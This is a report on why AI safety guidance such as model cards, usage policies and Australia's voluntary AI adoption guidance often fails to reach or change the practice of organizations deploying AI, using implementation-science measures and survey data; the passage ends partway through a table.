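# Why safety guidance fails to reach the organizations deploying AI systems

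## How safety guidance travels and how its uptake is measured

Safety guidance for artificial intelligence (AI) is any statement of what an organization should do to use an AI model safely. It includes the documents that AI companies publish with their models, the usage policies their customers accept, technical standards, official guides and laws. Most organizations that use AI did not build the model themselves. They buy access to it or a product that contains it, so most of what they know about using it safely has to come from someone else. Implementation science, which developed in medicine, studies how practices that work in trials get into routine use and why they often do not. It provides terms for describing the stage at which guidance fails to get through.

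### From model developer to deployer

A small clinic might want an assistant on its website to book appointments. Instead of training a language model, it buys the assistant from a software company. That company pays for access to a model from a *model developer*, an organization that trains a general-purpose AI model and offers it to others. The company writes instructions for the model, connects it to a calendar and sells the result to clinics. This makes it a *downstream developer*, someone who adapts another party's model or builds an application on it. The clinic is the *deployer* because it puts the assistant into use, though some laws define that word more narrowly. One organization can be both downstream developer and deployer, as when a hospital group with its own programmers builds an assistant and then runs it.

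Guidance enters this chain at several points. The model developer publishes a model card, which lists the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. It also publishes a usage policy, which the software company accepts when it signs up. The software company gives the clinic a manual and a contract. Other guidance comes from outside the chain, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or a law that puts duties directly on the clinic.

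Suppose the usage policy forbids medical advice unless a clinician reviews it. An engineer at the software company reads the policy and instructs the assistant to stick to bookings. The clinic's manager has a manual about calendars but has never heard of the policy. A patient then asks for an appointment next week about chest pain that began an hour ago. The assistant might offer an appointment, or it might tell the patient to call an ambulance. Only the clinic sees what its patients write, but nobody there knew to test how the assistant responds to messages like this one.

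In practice, the roles are less distinct than in the example. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that advanced general-purpose models blur the line between AI producers and users, because firms keep adapting the same model for new sectors. They found no standard way to list the components a system depends on or to assign responsibility for the connections between them. They say this creates blind spots where one party's work meets another's.

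Safety guidance first addressed the developers at the top of the AI supply chain. For example, Partnership on AI, which works with companies, civil society groups and academic institutions, wrote the original version of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) for "model providers", its term for model developers. On the guidance's website, a provider chooses a type of model and a type of release and gets a list of practices. These practices mention downstream developers mainly as people who should receive documentation from the provider. For specialized models that anyone can download, the minimum practice is only to provide documentation that follows prevailing industry standards. Telling downstream developers about intended uses, limitations and steps to mitigate risks is recommended but not part of the minimum.

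During a public comment period, respondents asked about other organizations in the AI supply chain. In 2024 Partnership on AI extended the guidance to model adapters, who fine-tune models, to the services that host models, and to application developers, with particular attention to open models. Under the extended guidance, adapters and application developers should add safety measures suited to their own use, such as content filters, and hosting services could check whether a model comes with adequate instructions for those downstream. The extended version also maps the whole chain, from chip makers to users. The map has no separate row for organizations that buy a finished AI product, such as a clinic, so they belong in the row for users, where the examples include finance companies and medical patients. Partnership on AI also concedes that decentralized deployment makes it hard to ensure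 that anyone follows guidance for open models.

### What implementation science adds

Wilson and Kislov (2022), in *Implementation Science*, found no use of the term "implementation science" in PubMed, the index of medical literature, before a journal with that title began in 2006. They answer "Not really" to the question of whether the field is a science, and describe it as an umbrella over psychology, sociology, economics and organization studies. The concern behind the field is much older. In the 1930s, a researcher named Glover showed that tonsillectomy rates varied widely across England and Wales, and argued that surgeons too often operated without adequate cause. Later, Lembcke measured doctors' performance against criteria set in advance and shared the results with them, a method now known as audit and feedback.

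The other root is research on how new ideas spread. In the 1950s the sociologist James Coleman and colleagues interviewed doctors in Illinois 15 months after the antibiotic tetracycline came out. Doctors with many ties to colleagues seemed to have learned about it from one another, while isolated doctors had to rely on journals and drug salesmen. Everett Rogers, known for studying how farming methods spread, reported a later analysis that attributed more of the drug's spread to advertising and company representatives than the original study had, but in both accounts it mattered a good deal who told doctors about the drug.

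That lesson became pressing in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when medicine began to produce clinical guidelines in large numbers. Lomas and colleagues in Canada recognized that guidelines alone were unlikely to change what doctors did. Researchers in the field therefore distinguish spreading information, which succeeds once the intended reader has the text, from implementation, which succeeds only when the reader's practice changes. Wilson and Kislov accordingly describe implementation studies as measuring the effects of deliberate efforts to introduce a practice, separately from whether the treatment itself works. Publishing a model card or usage policy and doing nothing more only spreads information.

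Ideas from implementation science apply only partly to AI guidance, because the field concerns practices that already have evidence behind them, and much AI guidance has little. Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about advanced AI, which they attribute to the pace of change. A deployer that ignores an AI guide may therefore not be making a mistake, unlike a hospital that ignores a proven treatment.

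### Reach, adoption, fidelity, adaptation, sustainment

Health researchers have written several overlapping sets of definitions. The best known is RE-AIM, which Glasgow and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999). The letters stand for reach, efficacy (later effectiveness), adoption, implementation and maintenance. *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019) defines reach as the number, proportion and representativeness of individuals willing to take part in a program. It defines adoption by the same measures, applied to the settings, such as clinics or schools, and the staff willing to start the program. In a program to help smokers quit, adoption is the share of clinics that agree to run it and reach is the share of smokers who join. Reviews of RE-AIM studies have found that researchers often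 confuse the two.

These words need different definitions for AI guidance because its recipients are organizations. *Reach* here means the share of deployers in the intended audience that receive and read the guidance. *Adoption* means the share of those reached that start to follow it. Both are measured among deployers, whereas RE-AIM measures reach among individuals and adoption among settings. The order also differs, because a deployer has to read a guide before following it, whereas Holtrop, Estabrooks and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and applying the RE-AIM framework*, note that settings must adopt a program before it can do anything for participants.

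The adapted measure counts deployers, so it gives a clinic with 400 patients the same weight as a hospital chain with four million. Evaluations that use it should also report how many people each deployer serves, where that number is known.

This report also defines adoption more strictly than some of the health literature does. In *Outcomes for implementation research* (2011), Proctor and colleagues proposed eight "implementation outcomes", including adoption, fidelity and sustainability, and distinguished them from clinical outcomes such as whether patients recover. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* restates their definition of adoption as the "intent, initial decision, or action" to use something. Intent is too weak a test for AI guidance, because a statement of principles takes little effort, so this report counts a deployer as an adopter only once it acts on the guidance.

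*Fidelity* is how closely adopters' practice matches the guidance in content, amount and quality. The standard account, *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll et al., 2007), equates fidelity with adherence and divides adherence into content, coverage, frequency and duration. Suppose a guide tells clinics to send their booking assistant fifty test messages every month, some of them describing emergencies. Content is whether the messages include emergencies, coverage is whether every branch and language gets tested, frequency is whether the test happens monthly, and duration is whether testing continues as long as the assistant runs. A clinic that ran the full test once, before launch, did well on content and badly on frequency. Carroll and colleagues treat quality of delivery as an influence on adherence, along with the complexity of the practice, the help people get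 with it and how willingly participants respond. Here quality counts as part of fidelity itself, because a test is of little use if nobody reads the results.

*Adaptation* is a change made to a practice to fit a new setting. Early RE-AIM studies reported fidelity but never adaptations. Glasgow and colleagues now treat adaptations as natural and think researchers should document them. *Implementation fidelity in a complex intervention promoting psychosocial well-being following stroke*, a study of support for stroke patients, uses the workable rule that delivery may vary as long as the core components reach the recipient. Under this rule, a clinic could rewrite the test messages in its patients' own languages, but it could not drop the emergencies on the ground that the assistant only handles bookings.

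Applying the rule requires knowing which component produces the effect, and there is little evidence of that kind for AI. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of how companies try to make AI fair, transparent and safe, and found only two that ran controlled experiments.

*Sustainment* is whether the practice continues after the launch, the funding or the attention ends. RE-AIM's term for this is maintenance, and six months is the earliest point to measure it. Holtrop and colleagues prefer to wait one to two years or more. Measuring later can change the result. Glasgow and colleagues cite a computer tool for lifestyle advice in primary care. Clinics that got theory-based training and support did better at first than clinics that got neither, but the difference faded over 24 months. AI adds a complication,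 because the developer may replace the model underneath a product after it has been tested, and the earlier results then no longer describe the model in use. Partnership on AI accordingly tells model providers to renew their governance processes after a significant update, but a deployer can do the same only if it knows about the update.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the measures combine. A government agency publishes a guide meant for 10,000 deployers, and half receive and read it. Of those readers, 40% start to follow it. Of those who start, 60% follow it closely, and 70% of that last group still do so two years later.

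10,000 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 840

| Stage | Share of the group before | Deployers left | Final number if this share alone rose by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50% | 5,000 | 1,008 |
| Adoption | 40% | 2,000 | 1,050 |
| Fidelity | 60% | 1,200 | 980 |
| Sustainment | 70% | 840 | 960 |

The guide ends up governing the practice of only 8.4% of the deployers it was written for, even though the four shares average 55% and none looks disastrous. This is because each share counts only the deployers left after the previous step. For example, the 60% who follow the guidance closely are 60% of adopters, which is 12% of all deployers. Readers of a compliance survey therefore need to check which group each percentage is based on.

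Effort could gain most at the stage with the lowest success rate, which here is adoption, at 40%. Raising adoption by ten percentage points would add 210 deployers to the final count, while the same increase in sustainment would add 120. The final count would be 2,100 if every reader adopted the guide, compared with 1,680 if every deployer read it. The number of deployers lost at each stage is a misleading guide to where effort would help most, because reach loses 5,000 and adoption only 3,000.

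The "could" in that sentence is needed for two reasons. A ten-point gain may be easy at one stage and very hard at another, and changing one share can change another. The 5,000 deployers who never read the guide are probably less interested than the 5,000 who did. If the agency got the guide to the rest and these new readers adopted at half the rate of the original readers, the final number would be 1,260, well short of 1,680.

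Health researchers have tried similar calculations. *How to use the RE-AIM framework to evaluate public health interventions* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) describes a scale from 0 to 1 for each RE-AIM dimension and an older formula in which impact equals reach times efficacy. *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues, 2006) set out to build summary measures because none yet captured the dimensions' combined impact. The figure of 840 counts deployers who do what the guide recommends, but it leaves out efficacy. If the recommended practice doesn't prevent harm, increasing the number of deployers who follow it won't help.

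### Four candidate explanations

Finding the stage where uptake is weak does not explain why it is weak. Four possible causes are worth testing against cases: deployers do not know about the guidance, cannot comply with it, have no reason to comply, or judge correctly that it does not fit their situation or would not help. Health research similarly separates causes from stages. *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)* treats the acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility of a practice as predictors of adoption, whereas Proctor and colleagues had listed them as outcomes alongside adoption.

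Most guidance assumes that ignorance is the problem, since publishing a document can fix little else. That assumption was fairly accurate a few years ago. Deng and colleagues report that in studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Later studies found much more awareness. But developers can be aware of a topic without having read a particular guide, so the trend does not show whether any given document reaches them.

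Inability can mean a lack of skill. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people charged with responsible AI work often lacked the expertise or training for it. Balayn and colleagues, for instance, reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. Inability can also mean a lack of control, which training would not fix. The clinic cannot retrain the model, may be unable to see the instructions the software company wrote, and has no say over when the model changes.

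A deployer may also know about safety guidance and be able to follow it, but have no reason to do so. Again, more than 120 studies mention that companies give this work low priority compared with shipping products. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners got more support from their leadership when customers asked for the work or when they could cite a current or expected regulation. Practitioners also feared that tight budgets would reduce the work to box-ticking. This is called *symbolic compliance*, where a company produces the paperwork a rule asks for without changing its practice. It complicates measuring uptake because it looks like adoption on paper.

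People who write guidance have the least incentive to consider that the deployer might be right. More than 100 studies in the review describe tools and guidelines as too abstract for real work. Bughin's 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organizations struggled to apply the responsible AI guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

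Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked for the same problem in NIST's framework. They had a language model play four roles at a lender, from executive to system owner, in three hard cases for each of two AI systems. A language model also scored the 120 responses. The simulated staff had little difficulty turning the framework into tasks for their own roles. The framework was a better fit for a conventional model that scores loan applications than for an assistant that underwriters consult as they work, where much of the risk lies in how people rely on the answers. The simulation is not evidence about real lenders, and Simons and Broniatowski do not present it as such, but it does offer a plausible mechanism by which guidance written with one kind of system in mind can work poorly for another, even when its readers are diligent.

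The three large counts from Deng and colleagues can't be used to rank the explanations, because the studies overlap, a single study can mention all of these obstacles, and the counts are of papers rather than firms. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with 27 participants on average, largely engineers, data scientists, designers and managers at companies that make AI products. Those companies are very different from a clinic that uses a booking assistant.

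The causes also overlap. A small business may not know about a guide because it has no reason to look for one. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small firms and startups recognized the importance of checking their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little room for it, a case of both inability and lack of reason.

Each explanation implies a different response from deployers when one condition changes. If a deployer simply did not know about the guidance, it will act once somebody tells it. If it cannot comply, it will try and get stuck, or ask for help. If it lacks a reason to comply, its behaviour should change when a customer, an insurer or an inspector starts to check, and change back when the checking stops. The claim that the guidance does not fit is harder to test, because it is also the most convenient excuse. Testing it requires evidence about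 results. If the claim is true, the people affected by AI systems should fare no worse when deployers set the guidance aside than when they follow it.

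## Model cards and the developers who build on shared models

The model card is often the first safety guidance written as a model passes from developer to deployer. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, which adopted it. The format borrows from nutrition labels on food and the datasheets that come with electronic parts. A card should let someone who did not train a model decide whether it suits their purpose. For example, if a card states that the developer never tested the model on medical questions, a software company using it to build a clinic's booking assistant has a reason to test the assistant with messages about chest pain before selling it.

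Model cards are mostly voluntary, although US regulators have required something similar for some health care software. Hugging Face's template has a section for bias, risks and limitations, but developers may leave it out. The European Union's AI Act requires model developers to give documentation to those who build on their models, but it generally exempts models released under free and open-source licences unless they pose systemic risk.

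### From a base model to its copies

A model card describes one model, but people often change a shared model and upload the result as a new one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over several generations. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, and thirteen were quantized, which means their numbers were stored less precisely so that they would run on cheaper hardware. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned models.

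Suppose the software company builds its booking assistant on one of those 128. IBM's card is on the page for IBM's model, and each person who modified the model after that had to write a new card or publish without one. Across the platform, Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated, apparently by the fine-tuning software. A short card is less of a problem if it links to the parent's card, but naming the parent is optional. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), Hugging Face cannot check whether the named parent is correct.

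Copying IBM's card word for word would not solve the problem, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parents to produce toxic content. Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses. Prompts designed to break a base model work better on its fine-tuned copies than prompts designed to break unrelated models. The software company therefore needs to know what IBM found and what has changed since, but the copy's card may include neither.

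Licence terms get lost too. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in about 15% of them. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. When a modified version has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard open-source licences that contain no such terms. Some of these changes may breach the original agreement, but someone who finds only the modified version has no reason to suspect a breach.

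A family tree also leaves out some of a model's ancestry. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgments of which answers are better. Model cards rarely disclose this in any standard way, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it "hidden heritage" in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A downstream developer cannot tell whether a model's tendency to refuse certain requests came from its maker or from another company's model.

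### How many cards describe risks

The largest count comes from Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a paper at the AIES conference on AI ethics. They started from about 700,000 projects on Hugging Face in June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that were usable as they stood. About 15.9% of these documented how the model performed in tests, and 2.2%, or roughly 10,000 models, documented risks and limitations. Only about 0.1% documented both and also gave a figure for carbon emissions.

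Other counts are much higher. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found a limitations section in 17.4% of the cards on the site in October 2022. Chae and colleagues reported safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. In a keyword check of 18 popular cards, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 mentioned intended use, limitations, risk or misuse.

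| Count | Models or cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 data | 32,111 cards | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024 data | 456,545 usable projects | Risk section with real content | 2.2% |
| Chae and colleagues, 2026 data | 500 most-downloaded models | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Keywords on use, limits, risk or misuse | 67% |

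The definitions explain part of the spread. Some training software creates a card with all the standard headings and the words "More information needed" under them. Chakraborti and colleagues removed such text before counting, which they say is why their figure is so much lower than earlier ones. A card can also contain a safety keyword without any useful information. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of broad warnings, for example that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of what the developer tested or how the model failed.

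The choice of models matters at least as much. Individuals uploaded about 88% of the projects in the large count, and only 5.5% of the projects had become part of an application on Hugging Face. Most of the missing risk sections therefore belong to models that hardly anyone builds on. In the 2022 data, fewer than half of all models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The figures for popular models are closer to what a deployer will find. Most of those models' cards include something on safety, but a large minority include nothing.

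Among the 500 most-downloaded models, however, Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between downloads and the amount of safety documentation. The amount depended instead on who made the model, and Meta and Google wrote more than most. Among 789 models that had competed on a public leaderboard, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the odds of a model having risk documentation fell by about half for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. Testing itself does not seem to be the problem, because in a broader group of about 7,100 models, those with test results had about 2.5 times the odds of having risk documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues blame the competition for rank.

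Chae and colleagues think better model cards would not be enough, because a card informs people without binding them. They propose joining the card to an acceptable use policy, which would list forbidden uses of the model, and a licence that would make the policy enforceable. At present the three documents are often separate or in conflict. Only 21.2% of the 500 models had a use policy, while 61.4% came with permissive open-source licences, which allow use for any purpose. A developer that lists forbidden uses on its website but releases the model under Apache 2.0 has arguably given away the right to enforce the list. American courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that a user never had to accept. Chae and colleagues would rewrite Apache 2.0 to include the use policy and to require every copy of the model to carry the model card in place of the copyright notice. The card would start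 with the model's ancestry, followed by the results of the developer's tests under realistic misuse.

This would fix the legal side, but it depends on people passing the licence along, and Laufer and colleagues' data suggest many do not. Chae and colleagues admit that developers of downloadable models can rarely see who breaks the terms. They suggest that hosting sites require users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, and that the sites remove models with a record of misuse. Those measures would work even if nobody went to court, and they seem to me the more promising part of the plan.

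### Why developers leave risks out

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had documented generative models on open platforms, and read the documentation of nine of them. Earlier research had mostly found that developers knew what belonged in a model card but lacked the time or support to write it, whereas these developers were unsure what to include.

Developers tended to report whatever was easy to measure. One tested a model for gender, race and age bias with a well-known benchmark because it was simple to run and others had used it. The same developer left out hallucinations because few companies reported them. Another considered bias and toxicity too hard to document because they vary across cultures. A third published no scores for a storytelling model because no good benchmark existed. Commercial and legal worries also kept information out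 of cards. One developer asked why anyone would want to advertise a model's weaknesses, and some said little about training data that might include copyrighted work.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the risk section. One developer saw no need to report bias because the training data was public, and thought other people might be checking it. Another told users to test the model again in their own application, which is sound advice but leaves the work to people who know less about the model. A third team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to avoid liability. The best risk sections came from teams with outside help. At one company, an ethics team had tried to provoke the model into offensive answers and helped write up the results.

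The interviewees volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than most. Two explanations for why deployers ignore guidance are that they can't follow it and that they have no reason to. The interviewees' difficulties look similar, but they arise before any guidance exists.

### How builders choose and check a model

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the developers who are supposed to use model cards. They interviewed 18 developers who build software on existing models, surveyed 86 others, and compared the answers with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm from AI.

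The developers said they cared about safety, and when the survey asked them to rate eight concerns from 1 to 5, the lowest average was 4.21. In the interviews, 14 of the 18 described testing a model's safety at some point, but far fewer described checks before choosing one. Five looked up information about the model's ethics or robustness, and three examined what was in the data. One developer also inspected the files for malicious code, a separate security problem. Eight relied on the company behind the model to have followed good safety practice, and four trusted popular models, libraries or datasets. Gao and colleagues conclude that checks at this early stage are often inadequate.

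The survey cannot confirm that conclusion because the researchers, to keep it short, asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. This excluded both the early checks and the reliance on reputation. The finding is therefore based on what 18 people brought up in interviews of about an hour, and some may have made checks they did not mention.

A small team has some reason to rely on reputation. Who made a model predicts how much safety documentation it has, and a large company has probably run tests that the team could not afford. But the reputation applies to the original model, so it is little help in judging a copy that strangers have modified several times. It is also little help in deciding whether even the original is suitable for a clinic.

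The survey and the incidents diverge most on suitability. "Irresponsible and unintended use", which includes relying too heavily on a system's answers, received the lowest importance rating of the eight concerns. Yet it appeared in 270 of the 874 incidents (30.9%), behind only unreliable models and harmful or biased output. A typical case is a company that lets software decide on layoffs without human review. The contrast is easy to overstate, since 81% of respondents still rated this concern very or extremely important, and harmful output scored only slightly higher, at 4.24. The incidents also come from other people's products, and the database includes only incidents that someone noticed and submitted. The result is still awkward for model cards, because preventing unintended use is a large part of their purpose.

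The same developers agreed most strongly that poor documentation and lack of staff were challenges, rating both 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee said that published test results often have little to do with the task at hand. That complaint fits the fourth explanation, that guidance may not suit the deployer's situation, better than it fits ignorance. However, keeping clear documentation of their own was among the developers' less frequent safety practices, so organizations that use their work may face poor documentation too.

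These findings are all self-reported by a small group. The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users to get 13 interviews, and found the other five participants through their own contacts. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers had to take their job descriptions largely on trust. People who agree to discuss safety are likely to care about it, and are also likely to make their own work sound careful. Both biases would make practice look better than it is, so the reports of weak checks are more believable than the high ratings.

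Money is part of the explanation. In the survey, 74% agreed that a lack of funds and time made safety work difficult, and 64% agreed that safety measures reduced performance. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, reports that safety tools duplicate one another and often do not work together, which adds to development time and therefore cost. The burden is heavier for developers who build on downloadable models, because models sold as an online service usually come with some filters already in place. The report gives no figures, and its authors favour open models and want more investment in tools for them, so it is better evidence of the type of cost than of its size.

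### Agents built on documented models

Even less documentation exists for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing websites or updating customer records with little supervision. Most agents combine a model from one company with instructions, tools and permissions from another, and the model card covers only the model.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Only four agents had their own system card, a safety report on a whole system: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents operate at the highest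 levels of autonomy, and developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent for only four of those. Leon Staufer, the lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent they built on it.

The index covers only public information, so an empty field does not prove that nobody ran a test. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments in four of 30 cases. Large customers may also receive unpublished documents under contract, while small ones probably have to rely on what is on the website.

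Products that let businesses build their own agents had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, and they also leave most of the safety work to the customer. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business create an agent by filling in templates and choosing which actions need approval. The business makes these choices without being able to inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the product's security, but it has not published the methods or results, so the business has little information to help it decide which actions should need approval.

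### Whether anyone reads the cards

Researchers have counted how many model cards exist, but there appears to be no published measurement of how often developers or deployers open one, how much of it they read, or how often it leads them to reject a model. Tang and colleagues list the readers of documentation as a topic for future research. There are small studies of readers. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), for instance, describes hour-long interviews, with a target of 20 analysts, about the documentation they use. Such interviews can show what confuses readers, but not how many people read the documentation.

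The few available anecdotes are discouraging. One developer in Tang and colleagues' study said that users skip the documentation and ask for recommendations on the chat service Discord. Another had written at length about ethics and never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations. A third, who writes model cards, found other people's too long to read. One objection to Chae and colleagues' proposal is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, seldom help the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards have more technically capable readers, which may be true, but such readers also skip long documents.

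Liang and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a test in November 2022. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately relative to the others.

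So cards may affect which models people use, but downloads are a poor measure of whether people read the cards. A program can download a model repeatedly without anyone opening its page, and a fuller card might attract users simply by making the model look well maintained. A rise in downloads also does not mean that people chose more safely, since an effective warning should sometimes reduce downloads. A variant of the experiment could test whether cards work as warnings by adding accurate information about a serious limitation to some of them and recording whether downloads fell among the users it affected.

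## Australia's voluntary AI guidance and small businesses

Developers write model cards for people who can interpret test results. A plumbing firm or a small clinic may use the same models but usually employs nobody who can do this. Australia has published AI safety guidance with such businesses in mind, and its government funds regular surveys of how they use AI. The surveys include plenty of information on what firms say they do, but almost none on who has read the guidance.

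### From ten guardrails to six practices

The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set out ten "guardrails", mainly for deployers, on matters such as risk management, testing and human oversight. The government released a proposal for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings on the same day. Ed Husic, then industry minister, presented the standard as something firms could use immediately in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*.

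Firms that were already advanced in AI found the standard useful, but most of those consulted wanted something simpler. In October 2025 the government replaced it with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. Julian Vido (2025), in *Unlocking AI's next leap forward*, welcomed the change on behalf of the accounting software company MYOB and wrote that smaller organizations could find the original standard hard to use.

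The guidance has two versions. "Foundations", for organizations new to AI, is ten pages long and lists 30 short actions, 13 of them under "getting started". The version for specialists has more than 70 numbered actions, some only for developers, and the National AI Centre says it includes every practice from the old standard. Only readers of Foundations therefore got shorter guidance.

### What one practice asks of a clinic

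To follow the short version's fifth practice, "test and monitor", the clinic with the booking assistant would first ask the software company for proof of proper testing. It would then decide how the assistant should behave, choose its own tests and run them before launch. After launch, it would watch for changes in the assistant's behaviour and for new risks, more closely where the stakes are higher. It would also extend its existing data and cybersecurity rules to the assistant, which handles patients' messages.

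After these "getting started" actions, the clinic should test the assistant by trying to make it fail. If the clinic's own risk screening flagged this use, it should also consider paying an outsider to test the assistant before launch, after significant changes and at regular intervals.

A manager can read all this in two minutes, but it includes no sample tests or pass mark. Someone who has never thought of the message about chest pain will not learn about it here. The specialist version sets out a more exact procedure, in which the clinic writes acceptance criteria, checks the supplier's methods and results against them, and has the accountable person approve the launch in writing, with reasons. But the clinic still has to work out what the criteria should be, which is the part a clinic without specialists is least able to do.

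### Counting the businesses that use AI

The government's main source on small firms is a monthly survey by the research company Fifth Quadrant. According to the National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption*, each round has 400 responses from businesses with up to 500 employees. Fifth Quadrant finds them through research panels and weights the answers by industry, location and size. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of these businesses had adopted AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026. A survey by the bank NAB, *Beyond the Hype* (2026), has a similar figure of about 40%.

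Official estimates of AI use are far lower. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, which draws on nearly 7,000 businesses, reports a rate of 12% overall, with about 11% for small and micro businesses, 22% for medium-sized ones and 35% for large ones. Timing explains some of the difference, since the Bureau asked about the year to June 2025. The monthly survey also lets firms answer that they are "in the process of implementing AI", and people who join research panels may be more comfortable with technology than other business owners.

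Reach is the share of AI deployers that have read the guidance, so it depends on which estimate of AI use is chosen. If 5% of all businesses had read the guidance, and all of those readers used AI, its reach would be about 42% using the official count and 12% using the monthly survey.

In the United States, too, larger firms are more likely to use AI. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* covers results up to May 2026, when around 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Use grew over the preceding months among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Neither the Australian nor the US official figures cover safeguards.

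In the monthly Australian survey, firms report which of ten safeguards they have in place, or choose "None of these". The most common safeguard is checking AI output before it affects customers, which about half of the firms currently using AI do. Telling customers about AI use and having a process for complaints are much less common.

That half is weak evidence that any guidance reached businesses, because an owner who reads an AI-written email before sending it may simply be careful. The wording also allows a plan to count as a practice. Firms that only intend to adopt AI within a year are also asked the question, so the options begin "We/We will". One of the ten options is being "committed to following best practice guidelines", which is an intention rather than an action.

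### Claimed practice and listed actions

The more detailed source is Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the National AI Centre sponsors. In April and May 2025, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people who were responsible for AI strategy, or significantly influenced it, at organizations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. It asked whether they had carried out each of 45 practices, planned to, or neither. Fifth Quadrant gave two points for each completed practice and one for each planned practice, then converted the totals to scores out of 100, which averaged 43.

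Firms get credit in the scoring for what they plan to do. A firm that planned to do everything but had not yet done any of it would score 50, enough to put it in the second-highest of four groups, which Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing".

The best-known Australian figures come from the previous edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), which found that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about responsible AI, while 29% had put it into practice. Husic took this to mean that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI responsibly and that only 29% were right. The National AI Centre's guidance cites the same figures but attributes them to the 2025 edition.

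Neither number is a share of firms. Fifth Quadrant took eight ethical principles and matched each with a statement about performance and one example of a practice. The 78% is the average agreement with the eight statements, and the 29% is the average for the eight practices. Four of the pairs show how a respondent could honestly accept the statement without having carried out the practice:

| Statement | Agreed | Matched practice | Had done it |
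|---|---|---|---|
| Our AI complies with privacy and security regulations | 84% | Reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 31% |
| Our AI is human-centred at its core | 82% | Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 22% |
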